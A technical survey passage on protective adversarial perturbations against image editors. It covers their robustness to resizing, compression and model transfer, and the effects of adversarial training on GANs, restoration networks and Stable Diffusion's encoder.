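For classifiers, researchers can also run AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks. Durgule reports that many models that had seemed robust did much worse against it. AutoAttack doesn't carry over directly to editors because it relies on class scores, which they don't produce. Editor studies rarely run the simpler checks either, though these would be useful even for editors without a defence. On FLUX.2, VETO's partial gradient gave a much stronger attack than the complete gradient, so a failed attack with the complete gradient would have made the editor look more robust than it is.

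## Do the attacks survive resizing, compression and a change of model?

In most of the experiments so far, the perturbed photo went straight into the model that the attack targeted. Photos posted online are usually processed first. A website may compress the photo, and the editor shrinks it before encoding it, because phone photos have 10 megapixels or more. Let T be all of this processing, so that the model receives T(x + δ). If the edit succeeds, the model may be robust to the perturbation, or T may have removed most of the perturbation, in which case even a very fragile model would produce a normal edit.

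The owner of a photo needs the perturbation to survive processing, such as resizing or compression, and still work on the editing model. If it fails, a developer needs to know whether the processing removed the perturbation or the perturbation was ineffective against the model, because an adaptive attack can take the processing into account.

### Why fine patterns disappear

Shrinking a photo by a factor s in each direction roughly replaces every block of s by s pixels with its average. A fine checkerboard of +ε and −ε averages out to zero. If the signs are random, the s² values in a block partly cancel, and the typical change becomes s times smaller. At ε = 4/255 and s = 8, the typical change is then half a level out of 255. Blotches much wider than eight pixels change little.

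JPEG compression has a similar effect. It splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones. The strength of a faint, fine pattern therefore often rounds to zero.

Gradient attacks tend to produce fine patterns. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* points out that PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which makes a perturbation computed at full resolution close to white noise. Natural photos have much more of their energy in coarse patterns. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, measured the frequency content of protected photos and found that existing protections add too much at high frequencies. Khachaturov and colleagues saw the same tendency in markpainting. On one watermarked picture, JPEG compression, blurring and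 low-pass filtering all weakened their attack considerably, although low-pass filtering also made the fill differ from what the model would normally produce.

### Shrinking by an unknown factor

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* measures how shrinking large photos affects their protections. Current editors work at roughly 0.25 to 4 megapixels, so they shrink a 12-megapixel photo by a factor between 1.7 and 7.1, and the owner doesn't know the exact factor. The researchers protected 160 photos with a median size of 11.3 megapixels at a budget of 4/255, shrank them by factors from 2 to 8, and prompted editing models for a watercolour or a snowy winter scene. They then measured the LPIPS distance between the edit of each protected photo and the edit of its original.

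Protections computed on a copy of about one megapixel and then enlarged did poorly. In the worst case over all factors, no published method of this kind exceeded 0.097 on the FLUX.2 editors. SRIM, the study's own method, reached 0.463 and 0.450 on the two sizes of FLUX.2-klein and 0.386 on the much larger FLUX.2-dev. The budget and the editors were the same, so most of the weak results came from perturbations that didn't reach the editors in a harmful form, and they don't show that the editors are robust.

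The study explains the loss with a "scale window". Suppose the attack is computed for a shrinking factor s₀ and the editor actually shrinks the photo by s. In a simplified linear model, the squared effect on the photo's code, as a share of the best possible at that scale, is

[ g(ν\* · s/s₀) / g(ν\*) ]²

Here g(ν) is the encoder's sensitivity to patterns of frequency ν, where ν = 1 is the finest pattern its input can hold, and ν\* is the frequency at which it is most sensitive. If s equals s₀, the perturbation has the right coarseness. If the editor shrinks the photo more than expected, the blotches become too fine, and beyond a certain point they vanish. If it shrinks the photo less, they are too coarse.

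The measurements confirm only one side of this window. For a photo of median size, computing the perturbation at one megapixel corresponds to s₀ ≈ 3.4, but the protections worked best at a factor of 2 and declined steadily from there. A possible reason is that noise too coarse to change the encoder's code much can still spoil the edit. In a separate test with noise of different frequencies, the code changed most at ν ≈ 0.2, but the finished edits changed most at the lowest frequencies.

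One remedy is to average the attack over random scales, as in expectation over transformation. SRIM instead tries to maximise the effect at the weakest scale:

maximise min over s of ‖E(R_s(x + δ)) − E(R_s(x))‖ / ‖E(R_s(x))‖ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where R_s shrinks the photo by s and E is the encoder. It chooses about six factors that cover the likely range. At each step it shrinks the photo by one of them, preferring those at which the perturbation has recently done least, and takes an ordinary gradient step. This needs 176 seconds per photo, compared with 134 to 155 for averaging. These are the LPIPS distances on the smaller FLUX.2-klein:

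| Protection | Shrunk by 2 | by 4 | by 6 | by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at one megapixel | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Mist, averaged over scales | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's loss, computed at one megapixel | 0.211 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over scales | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

SRIM's loss is no better than Mist's at a single resolution, and most of its advantage appears when the attack varies the scale. Concentrating on the weakest scale helps noticeably only at a factor of 8, which is outside the study's range of likely factors for a photo of median size. Simply averaging over scales with the right loss would therefore work almost as well for many photo owners.

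No single perturbation can be ideal at every scale, because the ideal blotch size differs between scales. In the linear model, one perturbation can guarantee only a limited share of the best effect across a range of scales. The upper limit on that share is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest resizing factors, so widening the ratio from 4 to 16 only halves the limit.

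### Compression and other changes

SRIM is less robust to compression, which its optimisation doesn't include. On 40 photos, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut its worst-case LPIPS from 0.398 to 0.150, while a slight blur cut it to 0.284. For the best published method, Mist averaged over scales, the same compression cut LPIPS from 0.166 to 0.101.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* gives a different ranking. After JPEG compression, the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5's ResNet blocks kept 82% of its effect on the CLIP score, but after random resizing and padding it kept only 19%. The larger budget, at least three times SRIM's, may explain much of the difference, because a stronger pattern is more likely to survive JPEG's rounding.

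Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, likewise found that compressing a protected photo at quality 75 or halving its size generally improved the edits. They describe the perturbations as partially suppressed.

Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude more optimistically in *PREEMPT* that routine processing generally doesn't defeat these protections. But they tested this by comparing the processed photo with the original, using networks that recognise faces, styles or objects, without running an editor. For a photo protected with PhotoGuard, similarity to the original was 0.900 before compression and 0.890 after compression at quality 50, while an unprotected photo scored 0.975 after the same compression. Traces of the perturbation therefore remain detectable, but the test doesn't show whether they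 still spoil an edit.

An attack can include the expected processing in its optimisation, as *DiE-VL* does with JPEG compression down to quality 80. At that quality, its edits scored 75% lower than NullEdit's on Step1X-Edit but only 23% lower on Qwen-Image-Edit. Without compression, on a larger set of edits, the differences were 81% and 72% respectively, so compression seems to weaken its advantage much more on Qwen-Image-Edit.

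A perturbation designed to survive one kind of processing doesn't necessarily survive another. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) computed perturbations for one image change at a time and tested each against 30 changes. Perturbations computed for changes other than blur did badly against all three types of blur in the test.

### Shaping the perturbation

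BlurGuard controls the frequencies directly. A segmentation program divides the photo into regions, and the method blurs the perturbation by a different amount σ_r in each:

x′ = x + Σ over r of M_r ⊙ blur(δ, σ_r)

where M_r marks region r. BlurGuard first chooses the amounts of blur so that the protected photo's frequency content stays close to the original's. It then optimises δ with PhotoGuard's encoder loss plus a penalty on any remaining difference in frequency content. Textured regions can hide finer patterns than smooth ones.

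Kim and colleagues tested this on 80 photos with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a budget of 16/255. They applied seven cleaning methods to each protected photo and kept the least protected result. The table lists the FID of the edits, where higher means more disruption.

| Protection | Before cleaning | After the most effective cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 202 | 92 | 46% |
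| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM with the score-distillation shortcut | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard's 93% is impressive partly because it is the weakest of the five methods on an uncleaned photo. After cleaning, it leads AdvDM by only about 10%. It does better on inpainted faces, where its FID after cleaning was 163, compared with 134 for the next best method. The choice of loss also matters, since shaping Mist's perturbation in the same way raised its FID after cleaning from 91 to 138, while shaping AdvDM's added only four points.

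Kim and colleagues argue that a perturbation lasts longer if it looks statistically natural. Their ablation supports this only in part. Removing the penalty on frequency content while keeping the learned blur slightly raised FID after cleaning, to 114.0, and made the perturbation far more visible. The durability seems to come from the blur, while the penalty mainly makes the perturbation harder to see.

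### From one inpainter to another

Cleaning a photo with a different generative model can also remove a perturbation's effect. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the limited transfer of perturbations between models.

Markpainting shows that attacks can transfer poorly between models. Khachaturov and colleagues computed perturbations on the inpainter RN and tested the perturbed images on five others. At a budget of 0.3, where the perturbation is very visible, the loss to the target fell by 86% on RN, 14% on RFR, 12% on EdgeConnect, 11% on CRFILL, 3% on Generative and 1% on GMCNN. At 0.05, it fell by no more than about 6% on any of the five other models.

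These averages don't clearly support their suggestion that shared training data helps perturbations transfer between RN and CRFILL, which were both trained on Places2. RFR was trained on Paris streets or faces, yet its output matched the target at least as well as CRFILL's. Perturbations also transferred between versions of the same inpainter trained on different data, but the results varied widely from picture to picture.

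### Between versions of Stable Diffusion

Transfer is much stronger within the Stable Diffusion family, though not in both directions. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tests perturbations from one model on three others. The table shows how many points the CLIP score fell when the attack targeted the ResNet blocks.

| Computed on | Tested on 1.4 | Tested on 1.5 | Tested on 2.1 | Tested on InstructPix2Pix |
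|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 2.90 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.81 | 4.85 | 3.55 | 1.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 4.05 | 0.55 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.51 | 2.80 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Perturbations made on version 1.5 damage version 2.1 almost as much as those made on version 2.1 itself, while perturbations made on 2.1 do little more damage to the older versions than random noise. The researchers conclude that version 2 inherited version 1's defects and added new ones. A simpler explanation is that version 2.1 is more easily disturbed by perturbations made on other models. Those made on InstructPix2Pix also affect it two to three times as much as they affect versions 1.4 and 1.5.

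The table also shows why a failed transfer is poor evidence of robustness. Version 1.5 loses only 0.80 points when the perturbation was made on version 2.1, but 4.85 when it was made on version 1.5 itself.

Encoder attacks, by contrast, transferred almost perfectly between the three Stable Diffusion versions, though they were weak in this study. On version 2.1, the CLIP score after an encoder attack was between 30.60 and 30.65, whichever version the attack used. On version 1.5, it was between 33.82 and 33.84. One would expect this if the versions have nearly the same encoder.

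### Across architectures

In *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer to and from Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer denoiser. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits for PhotoGuard's encoder attack on 100 pictures.

| Computed on | Tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Tested on InstructPix2Pix | Tested on Stable Diffusion 3 |
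|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.466 | 0.365 | 0.326 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.437 | 0.380 | 0.322 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.443 | 0.338 | 0.380 |

Each model reacts most to perturbations made for it, but only slightly more than to those made for other models. This comparison may overstate how well the attacks transfer, because it has no random-noise control. In *SPIN*'s tests, noise alone changed Stable Diffusion 3's edits almost as much as the weakest attacks did, but it had much less effect on InstructPix2Pix. Much of the apparent transfer to Stable Diffusion 3 may therefore be an effect that any noise would have, while the transfer to InstructPix2Pix probably comes from the attacks themselves.

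Zhang, Dong and colleagues also propose TDAE, an addition to existing attacks. It favours perturbations whose effect changes little when the pixels shift slightly, and it periodically adjusts the prompt's internal representation to restore the edit before attacking again. Adding TDAE to an attack on cross-attention raised LPIPS from 0.349 to 0.366 when perturbations made on InstructPix2Pix were applied to Stable Diffusion 3. The gain on InstructPix2Pix was larger, from 0.397 to 0.440, so TDAE seems to strengthen the attack in general more than it improves transfer.

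Attacks transfer more reliably between models that share a component. The three FLUX.2 editors in the scale study have the same encoder, and the researchers tested them all on one set of protected photos. SRIM lost some of its effect on FLUX.2-dev, whose denoiser is eight times the size of the smallest editor's, but its worst-case LPIPS there was still more than twice that of the best published method. A developer who builds a new editor on a published encoder therefore exposes it to perturbations that people can compute from the encoder alone.

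## How far does adversarial training protect GANs and image-restoration networks?

The attacks described so far targeted networks trained on unperturbed photos. To make a model more robust, a developer can train it on perturbed photos, using the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers have tried this on face editors, deblurring networks and denoisers. The linear inpainter, whose worst case has an exact formula, helps explain their results.

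### The training loss of a linear inpainter

Suppose a missing pixel has the true value y, and the inpainter fills it with a weighted sum of the known pixels. Its error on the untouched photo is

e = y − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A perturbation with budget ε can shift the fill by up to ε · Σ|wᵢ| in either direction. The attacker chooses the direction that leads away from y, so the worst squared error is

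( |e| + ε · Σ|wᵢ| )² = e² + 2ε · |e| · Σ|wᵢ| + ε² · (Σ|wᵢ|)²

Adversarial training minimises the average of this expression over the training photos. The first term on the right is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the formula for linear regression in general.

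The penalty can reverse the choice between two inpainters. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the inpainter whose absolute weights add up to 1 has an error of 0.10 on a clean photo, and the one whose absolute weights add up to 10 has an error of 0.05. Ordinary training selects the second. At ε = 8/255, their worst errors are 0.13 and 0.36, so adversarial training selects the first, even though its clean error is twice as large. The choice changes at an ε of only about 1.4/255.

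Adversarial training with a per-pixel budget doesn't push the inpainter to rely on many pixels, because the penalty depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.01 get the same penalty. The penalty mainly discourages large positive and negative weights that cancel each other out, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero, much like the Lasso, a standard method for fitting a model with few inputs. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost the same weights.

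A limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length does favour spreading the weight, because the penalty then depends on √(Σwᵢ²), which is 1 for the single weight and 0.1 for the hundred small ones.

### Why a network shouldn't ignore the photo

If the budget is large enough, the best weights are all zero. Let each pixel value stand for its difference from the average. By a result of Ribeiro and colleagues, zero weights are then optimal exactly when

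ε ≥ max over i of | average of xᵢ · y | / average of |y|

Such an inpainter paints the average grey into every hole, which is perfectly robust and useless.

The attack budget at which this happens depends on how well the known pixels predict the missing one. If pixel values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is about 0.31 times the strongest correlation between the missing pixel and any known one. Near the edge of a hole, that correlation is close to 1, so the threshold is around 80/255. Deep inside a large hole, it may be only 0.1, in which case a budget of 8/255 is enough to make plain grey the best answer. Deep networks can combine pixels in more useful ways, but adversarial training also pushes them to become robust by using less of the photo.

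### Adversarial training of StarGAN

Ruiz and colleagues tried two forms of adversarial training on StarGAN, the network that changes hair colour, gender or age. The first uses the modified GAN loss from the first section, which perturbs only the photo that the generator G edits. The second also perturbs what the discriminator D sees:

E[log D(x + δ₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + δ₂, c) + δ₃))]

Here δ₁ perturbs the real photo, δ₂ the generator's input, and δ₃ the generator's output. A discriminator that small perturbations can fool presumably gives the generator poor training feedback.

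Training used 10-step PGD with ε = 0.1 and ran for 50,000 iterations. The test attacks used ε = 0.05 and had full access to the defended network. Some versions also blurred the photo before editing it, and the attacker computed the gradient through the blur. The threshold for counting an output as disrupted was again 0.05, measured from the defended network's own clean output.

| Defence | FGSM: mean squared distance | FGSM: disrupted | PGD: mean squared distance | PGD: disrupted |
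|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 100% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Blur | 0.048 | 37.6% | 0.133 | 89.2% |
| Generator training | 0.032 | 15.6% | 0.186 | 95.2% |
| Generator and discriminator training | 0.036 | 17.2% | 0.136 | 87.6% |
| Generator training and blur | 0.039 | 21.6% | 0.099 | 61.2% |
| Generator and discriminator training, and blur | 0.026 | 10.4% | 0.062 | 37.2% |

Training both networks removed a similar share of the error under both attacks, 90% under single-step FGSM and 86% under PGD. But the share of disrupted outputs fell to 17.2% under FGSM and only to 87.6% under PGD, because outputs count as disrupted when their error is above a fixed threshold of 0.05. The average error under FGSM starts at 0.377, so removing 87% of it brings the average below the threshold. Under PGD it starts at 0.981, so the defence would have to remove 95%.

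Adversarial training made the network much more robust, but it is still fragile. Under PGD, the average absolute change in the output fell from 0.863 to 0.281, which is still more than five times the perturbation budget. Most edits still have very noticeable distortions, so the attack still works for someone who wants to protect a photo.

Adversarial training also did no better than a simple blur against an attacker who knew about the defence. Under PGD, the average distance was 0.136 when both networks were adversarially trained and 0.133 with blur alone. Combining the two defences worked better than using either one.

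Blur is more effective when the attacker doesn't expect it. Ruiz and colleagues found that, in this case, even a mild blur could neutralise a perturbation while keeping the edit's quality. They countered with a "spread-spectrum" attack, which switches to another type or strength of blur after each gradient step. It worked about as well as averaging over all K blurs at every step and was roughly K times faster.

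The StarGAN experiment has no score for how well the defended network edits clean photos, so some of the measured improvement could come from a generator that edits less. A network that returned every photo unedited would do extremely well in the table, because a perturbation of 0.05 would change each output value by at most 0.05, for a squared distance of at most 0.0025, far below the threshold.

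### Which restoration networks are fragile?

Restoration networks repair damaged photos, for example by removing noise or blur. Researchers usually make the damaged version from a good photo, or record both, so they can compare the network's output with the good photo. This makes it easier to see how much a defence reduces the quality of the repair.

In *Deep Image Destruction* (2021), Choi, Zhang and colleagues attacked 16 networks that colourise, deblur, denoise, enlarge or translate pictures, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Denoisers were hard to attack, probably because they learn to remove patterns that don't belong in a photo. Networks for the other tasks have to reconstruct missing information and tend to amplify the perturbation. The study didn't test inpainting networks, but they also have to reconstruct missing information.

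Training with a discriminator seems to make image-restoration networks more vulnerable to attack. SRResNet and SRGAN, which enlarge photos, have the same structure, but SRGAN's training includes a GAN loss that encourages sharp textures. SRGAN's outputs were more corrupted under attack. Because the GAN loss rewards convincing detail, it may also train the network to turn faint perturbations into detail.

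Choi, Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences. All of them reduced the damage, but none removed it. JPEG compression of the input reduced it the most but also did the most harm to clean photos. Only self-ensembling, which combines the network's outputs for several flipped and rotated copies of a photo, preserved clean quality better than adversarial training did.

### Deblurring transformers

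In *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training more precisely. They studied Restormer, a transformer for image restoration, and two simplified relatives, Baseline and NAFNet. The networks had to sharpen photos from GoPro, a collection of 3,214 blurred photos with sharp counterparts.

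For each training batch, they perturbed half of the photos with single-step FGSM at 8/255 and left the other half clean. The network f learned to minimise the sum of both losses:

Σ over clean photos of L(f(x), y) + Σ over perturbed photos of L(f(x + δ), y)

where x is the blurred photo and y the sharp one. The clean half is there to preserve quality on ordinary photos. The table gives the PSNR between the output and the sharp photo, in decibels, with and without a 20-step PGD attack at about 8/255.

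| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 30.25 | 7.58 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 30.37 | 7.85 | 12.24 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 29.91 | 5.95 | 12.73 |

The attack destroys the output of all three networks when they have had only ordinary training. Adversarial training raises Restormer's score under attack by 14 decibels, meaning its squared error is about 25 times smaller. Baseline and NAFNet gain only 4.4 and 6.8 decibels and still produce badly damaged pictures.

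Adversarial training lowers scores on clean photos by 1.7 decibels for Restormer, 2.1 for Baseline and 3.0 for NAFNet. A loss of 3 decibels means roughly twice the squared error. NAFNet was the best of the three on clean photos before adversarial training and the worst afterwards, so rankings after ordinary training can be a poor guide to which network to train adversarially.

Even with its improvement, Restormer's score under attack is still almost nine decibels below its clean score. It falls as the attack gets longer, from 24.5 after five steps to 23.5 after ten and 21.6 after twenty, and would probably fall further with more steps. Single-step training may also partly explain why Baseline and NAFNet gained so little, because a network can learn to resist one large step without resisting many smaller ones.

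### Does the architecture explain the gains?

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer benefits more because it is larger and uses self-attention, which the two simplified networks replace with a mechanism that needs less computation. Their additional experiments make the self-attention explanation less convincing.

They built an "Intermediate" network, halfway between Baseline and NAFNet, which also lacks Restormer's self-attention. After adversarial training, it scored 20.2 decibels under the 20-step attack. A version with ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, reached 21.8, slightly more than Restormer, so self-attention is not necessary for a large gain. Without adversarial training, the ReLU version was also the least fragile of the five networks, but its score of 10.3 decibels is still a very poor restoration.

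The Intermediate network may be robust partly because it sharpens less. With ordinary training, it hardly sharpened even unperturbed photos. Agnihotri and colleagues also acknowledge that their more robust networks still leave pictures noticeably blurry. A deblurring network has to amplify faint edges, so one that amplifies less is less vulnerable to attack but also less useful. The PSNR of the blurred photos would be a helpful baseline, since a network whose output scores lower than its input has made the photo worse.

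### CosPGD and the choice of attack

PGD adds up the errors of all pixels, so it can raise the total by making some pixels much worse while leaving others almost intact. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, propose an attack that shifts the effort towards pixels that are still correct. It takes ordinary PGD steps but maximises

Σ over pixels i of cos( ψ(f(x)ᵢ), ψ(yᵢ) ) · L( f(x)ᵢ, yᵢ )

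where ψ is the softmax, a function that converts a set of values into positive shares adding up to one. The cosine is close to one where output and correct answer agree, and lower where they differ. The attack therefore gives less weight to pixels that it has already changed.

CosPGD helps a lot in segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a type of object, because increasing a pixel's loss further achieves nothing once its label is wrong. On DeepLabV3, PGD lowered the standard overlap score to 6.8%, while CosPGD lowered it almost to zero.

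In the deblurring tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, CosPGD and PGD gave nearly identical results on Restormer and Baseline. With ordinary training, only NAFNet showed a clear difference. Its output scored 8.7 decibels after five CosPGD steps and 10.3 after five PGD steps, but by 20 steps the gap had shrunk to 0.1 decibels. After adversarial training, PGD was the stronger attack on NAFNet at five and ten steps.

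The definition of CosPGD offers a possible explanation. If the softmax runs over a pixel's three colour values, brightening all three by the same amount leaves its output unchanged. The cosine then stays at one however large the error is, and CosPGD behaves like PGD. Only errors in colour reduce a pixel's weight. NAFNet produces strong colour errors under attack, which fits this explanation, but the Intermediate network also produces them, and the two attacks were equally strong on it.

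The number of steps mattered more than the choice between these attacks. At a budget of about 2/255, one CosPGD step left the ordinarily trained Intermediate network at 25.1 decibels, compared with 21.4 for Baseline and 22.5 for NAFNet. After three steps, Intermediate had dropped to 10.4, while Baseline and NAFNet were at 17.2 and 18.8, so a single-step test would have ranked the least robust of the three networks first.

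### Does robustness always reduce clean quality?

*Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) found that adversarial training reduced a denoiser's loss in quality under attack from 0.8 decibels to 0.1. The adversarially trained network did no worse on photos with ordinary random noise and left fewer artefacts.

Denoising is a favourable case for adversarial training, because removing a perturbation is close to the network's normal task and the attacks did little damage to begin with. The test perturbations also came from attacks on two existing denoisers, DnCNN and DnCNN-B, so an attack recomputed on the newly trained network might reduce image quality by more than 0.1 decibels.

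Training can also balance the two goals explicitly. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022) adds a second term to the ordinary loss. This term, weighted by α, measures the distance between the network's outputs for a noisy photo and for its perturbed version. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. The second term encourages stable output, while the ordinary loss keeps the network from achieving stability by ignoring its input.

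Outside image generation, adversarial training can still substantially reduce clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that three epochs of plain adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two place-recognition networks by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points. A modified method lowered it by only 2.2 and 1.4 points over the same period.

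### Robustness from the design of a GAN

Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou (2018), in *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, sought robustness without training on attacks. Their model, RoCGAN, has two paths during training. One turns a damaged picture s into a restored one, and the other is an autoencoder for the undamaged picture y. Both paths share a decoder, and an additional loss pulls their codes together:

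Σ ‖ e_G(s) − e_AE(y) ‖

where e_G and e_AE are the two encoders. The shared decoder learns to produce undamaged pictures, which should make it less likely to turn a slightly wrong code into something unnatural. The autoencoder's encoder is unnecessary after training, so RoCGAN runs as fast as an ordinary conditional GAN.

In a test on face denoising, a single FGSM step with ε = 0.01 lowered the ordinary GAN's SSIM from 0.803 to 0.756 and RoCGAN's from 0.834 to 0.805. RoCGAN scored higher before the attack and lost about a third less. But the attack was weak, with only one small step on 64×64-pixel images, and the StarGAN results show that repeated steps can do much more damage.

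Chrysos and colleagues also trained RoCGAN for "sparse inpainting", in which half of the pixels, scattered across the picture, are black. They tested that version with more missing pixels but not with adversarial perturbations. With 75% of the pixels missing, RoCGAN's advantage in SSIM on faces was 0.007 with four layers in the encoder and decoder and 0.111 with five.

### The missing experiment on inpainting

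No published study appears to have adversarially trained an inpainting network and then attacked it. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (2024) lists robustness research on removing rain, haze, blur and reflections and on enlarging photos, but none on inpainting.

Some related work uses adversarial attacks to inpaint images. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) fills holes using an adversarially trained classifier. PGD changes the picture to raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label, while a penalty discourages changes outside the hole. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) tries the same with segmentation networks. Because the attack itself fills the hole in both papers, neither tests whether an inpainting model can be made robust.

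The closest method is in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020), which trains a network to recover a picture x from measurements Ax. A second network learns to generate the most harmful perturbation for each input, so training doesn't need a separate gradient search each time. Inpainting is the special case where A deletes the pixels in the hole.

For an inpainter f with mask M, the usual training goal would become

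min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M), x ) ]

The experiment should be feasible because the complete training photos provide the correct x, and the repeated attacks need only a manageable amount of compute on a network as small as LaMa.

The loss is harder to choose. If it compares the attacked fill with the original photo, it penalizes plausible fills that differ from the photo. Comparing the attacked fill with the network's own clean fill avoids this, but a network that paints the same thing everywhere would then score well. Using both comparisons, as the denoising method does with the weight α, would be a reasonable start. The test would need one attack that disturbs the fill and another that steers it toward a chosen result, since GMCNN was easy to disturb but hard to steer. It should also report quality on clean images separately for large holes, where the linear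 inpainter first stops using the photo.

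## How far does adversarial training protect diffusion editors, and what does it do to image quality?

A diffusion editor runs its denoiser dozens of times, while face editors and deblurring networks compute their output in one pass. Adversarially training the whole editor would mean attacking the full sequence of denoising steps for every training photo, so researchers have trained the encoder and the denoiser separately.

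The encoder is the natural place to start adversarial training because it is small and, in older latent diffusion models, enlarges perturbations before they reach the denoiser. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) supports this choice with another experiment, in which PGD lost much of its effect when it attacked the latent code directly, without the encoder's gradients.

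### Retraining the encoder

Lee and colleagues call their method SRL-VAE, short for smooth robust latent VAE. It starts from Stable Diffusion's finished autoencoder. For each training photo x, PGD looks for the perturbation that most damages the picture after encoding and decoding:

maximise ‖ D(E(x + δ)) − x ‖² + λ · LPIPS( D(E(x + δ)), x ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and λ the weight of the perceptual distance. The encoder's weights then change so as to reduce the same two terms plus a third, the originality loss:

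α · ( ‖ μ − μ₀ ‖² + ‖ ln σ² − ln σ₀² ‖² )

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance that the new encoder gives the clean photo, and μ₀ and σ₀² are the original encoder's. This term keeps the new encoder compatible with the existing denoiser, and the decoder stays frozen, so the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished editor.

Lee and colleagues trained at 256 by 256 pixels on 100,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of web images selected for their looks. They trained the encoder for 5,000 steps with 20 pictures per step, using each picture once. Each attack took ten steps of 0.02. Training took about seven hours on four 24 GB graphics cards, and the finished editor runs no slower than before.

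The SRL-VAE paper describes its method as the first adversarial training method for VAEs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) had already trained such models adversarially, but it perturbed the latent codes given to the decoder rather than the photos given to the encoder.

### Edits of protected photos

To test the new encoder, Lee and colleagues protected 100 ImageNet photos with PhotoGuard's encoder attack at 16/255, with Mist at 8/255 and with Glaze at its strongest setting. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then edited them by adding noise and denoising under a new prompt, at half the maximum edit strength. That strength was a reasonable choice because stronger edits replace more of the photo and can weaken a perturbation by themselves. The table compares edits of the protected photos with edits of the originals.

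| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP similarity, original encoder | CLIP similarity, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

SRL-VAE lowers FID by 69% against PhotoGuard, 59% against Mist and 34% against Glaze. PhotoGuard's nominal perturbation budget was twice the one used in training, so the improvement extends beyond the training budget.

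The three protections start with very different FID values but end with similar ones, between 57 and 68. With only 100 pictures, FID is high even when two sets differ little, so any slight change to the photos might produce much of the remaining distance. The comparison doesn't include edits of photos with random noise added, which would have shown how much.

The new encoder also resisted Nightshade, which perturbs training images so that a model trained on them generates, for example, a car when prompted for a cake. The attack's success rate stayed low even at a perturbation size of 15/255.

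### Quality on clean photos

A more robust encoder is of little use if it blurs ordinary photos, so the next table shows how well the autoencoder rebuilds 5,000 clean COCO photos with and without the originality loss.

| Encoder | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| SRL-VAE without originality loss | 26.55 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

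SRL-VAE beats the original encoder on three of the four measures and does slightly worse on LPIPS. On 50,000 ImageNet photos, PSNR also improved, from 23.53 to 24.48, while LPIPS worsened from 0.15 to 0.16. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve both fidelity and robustness.

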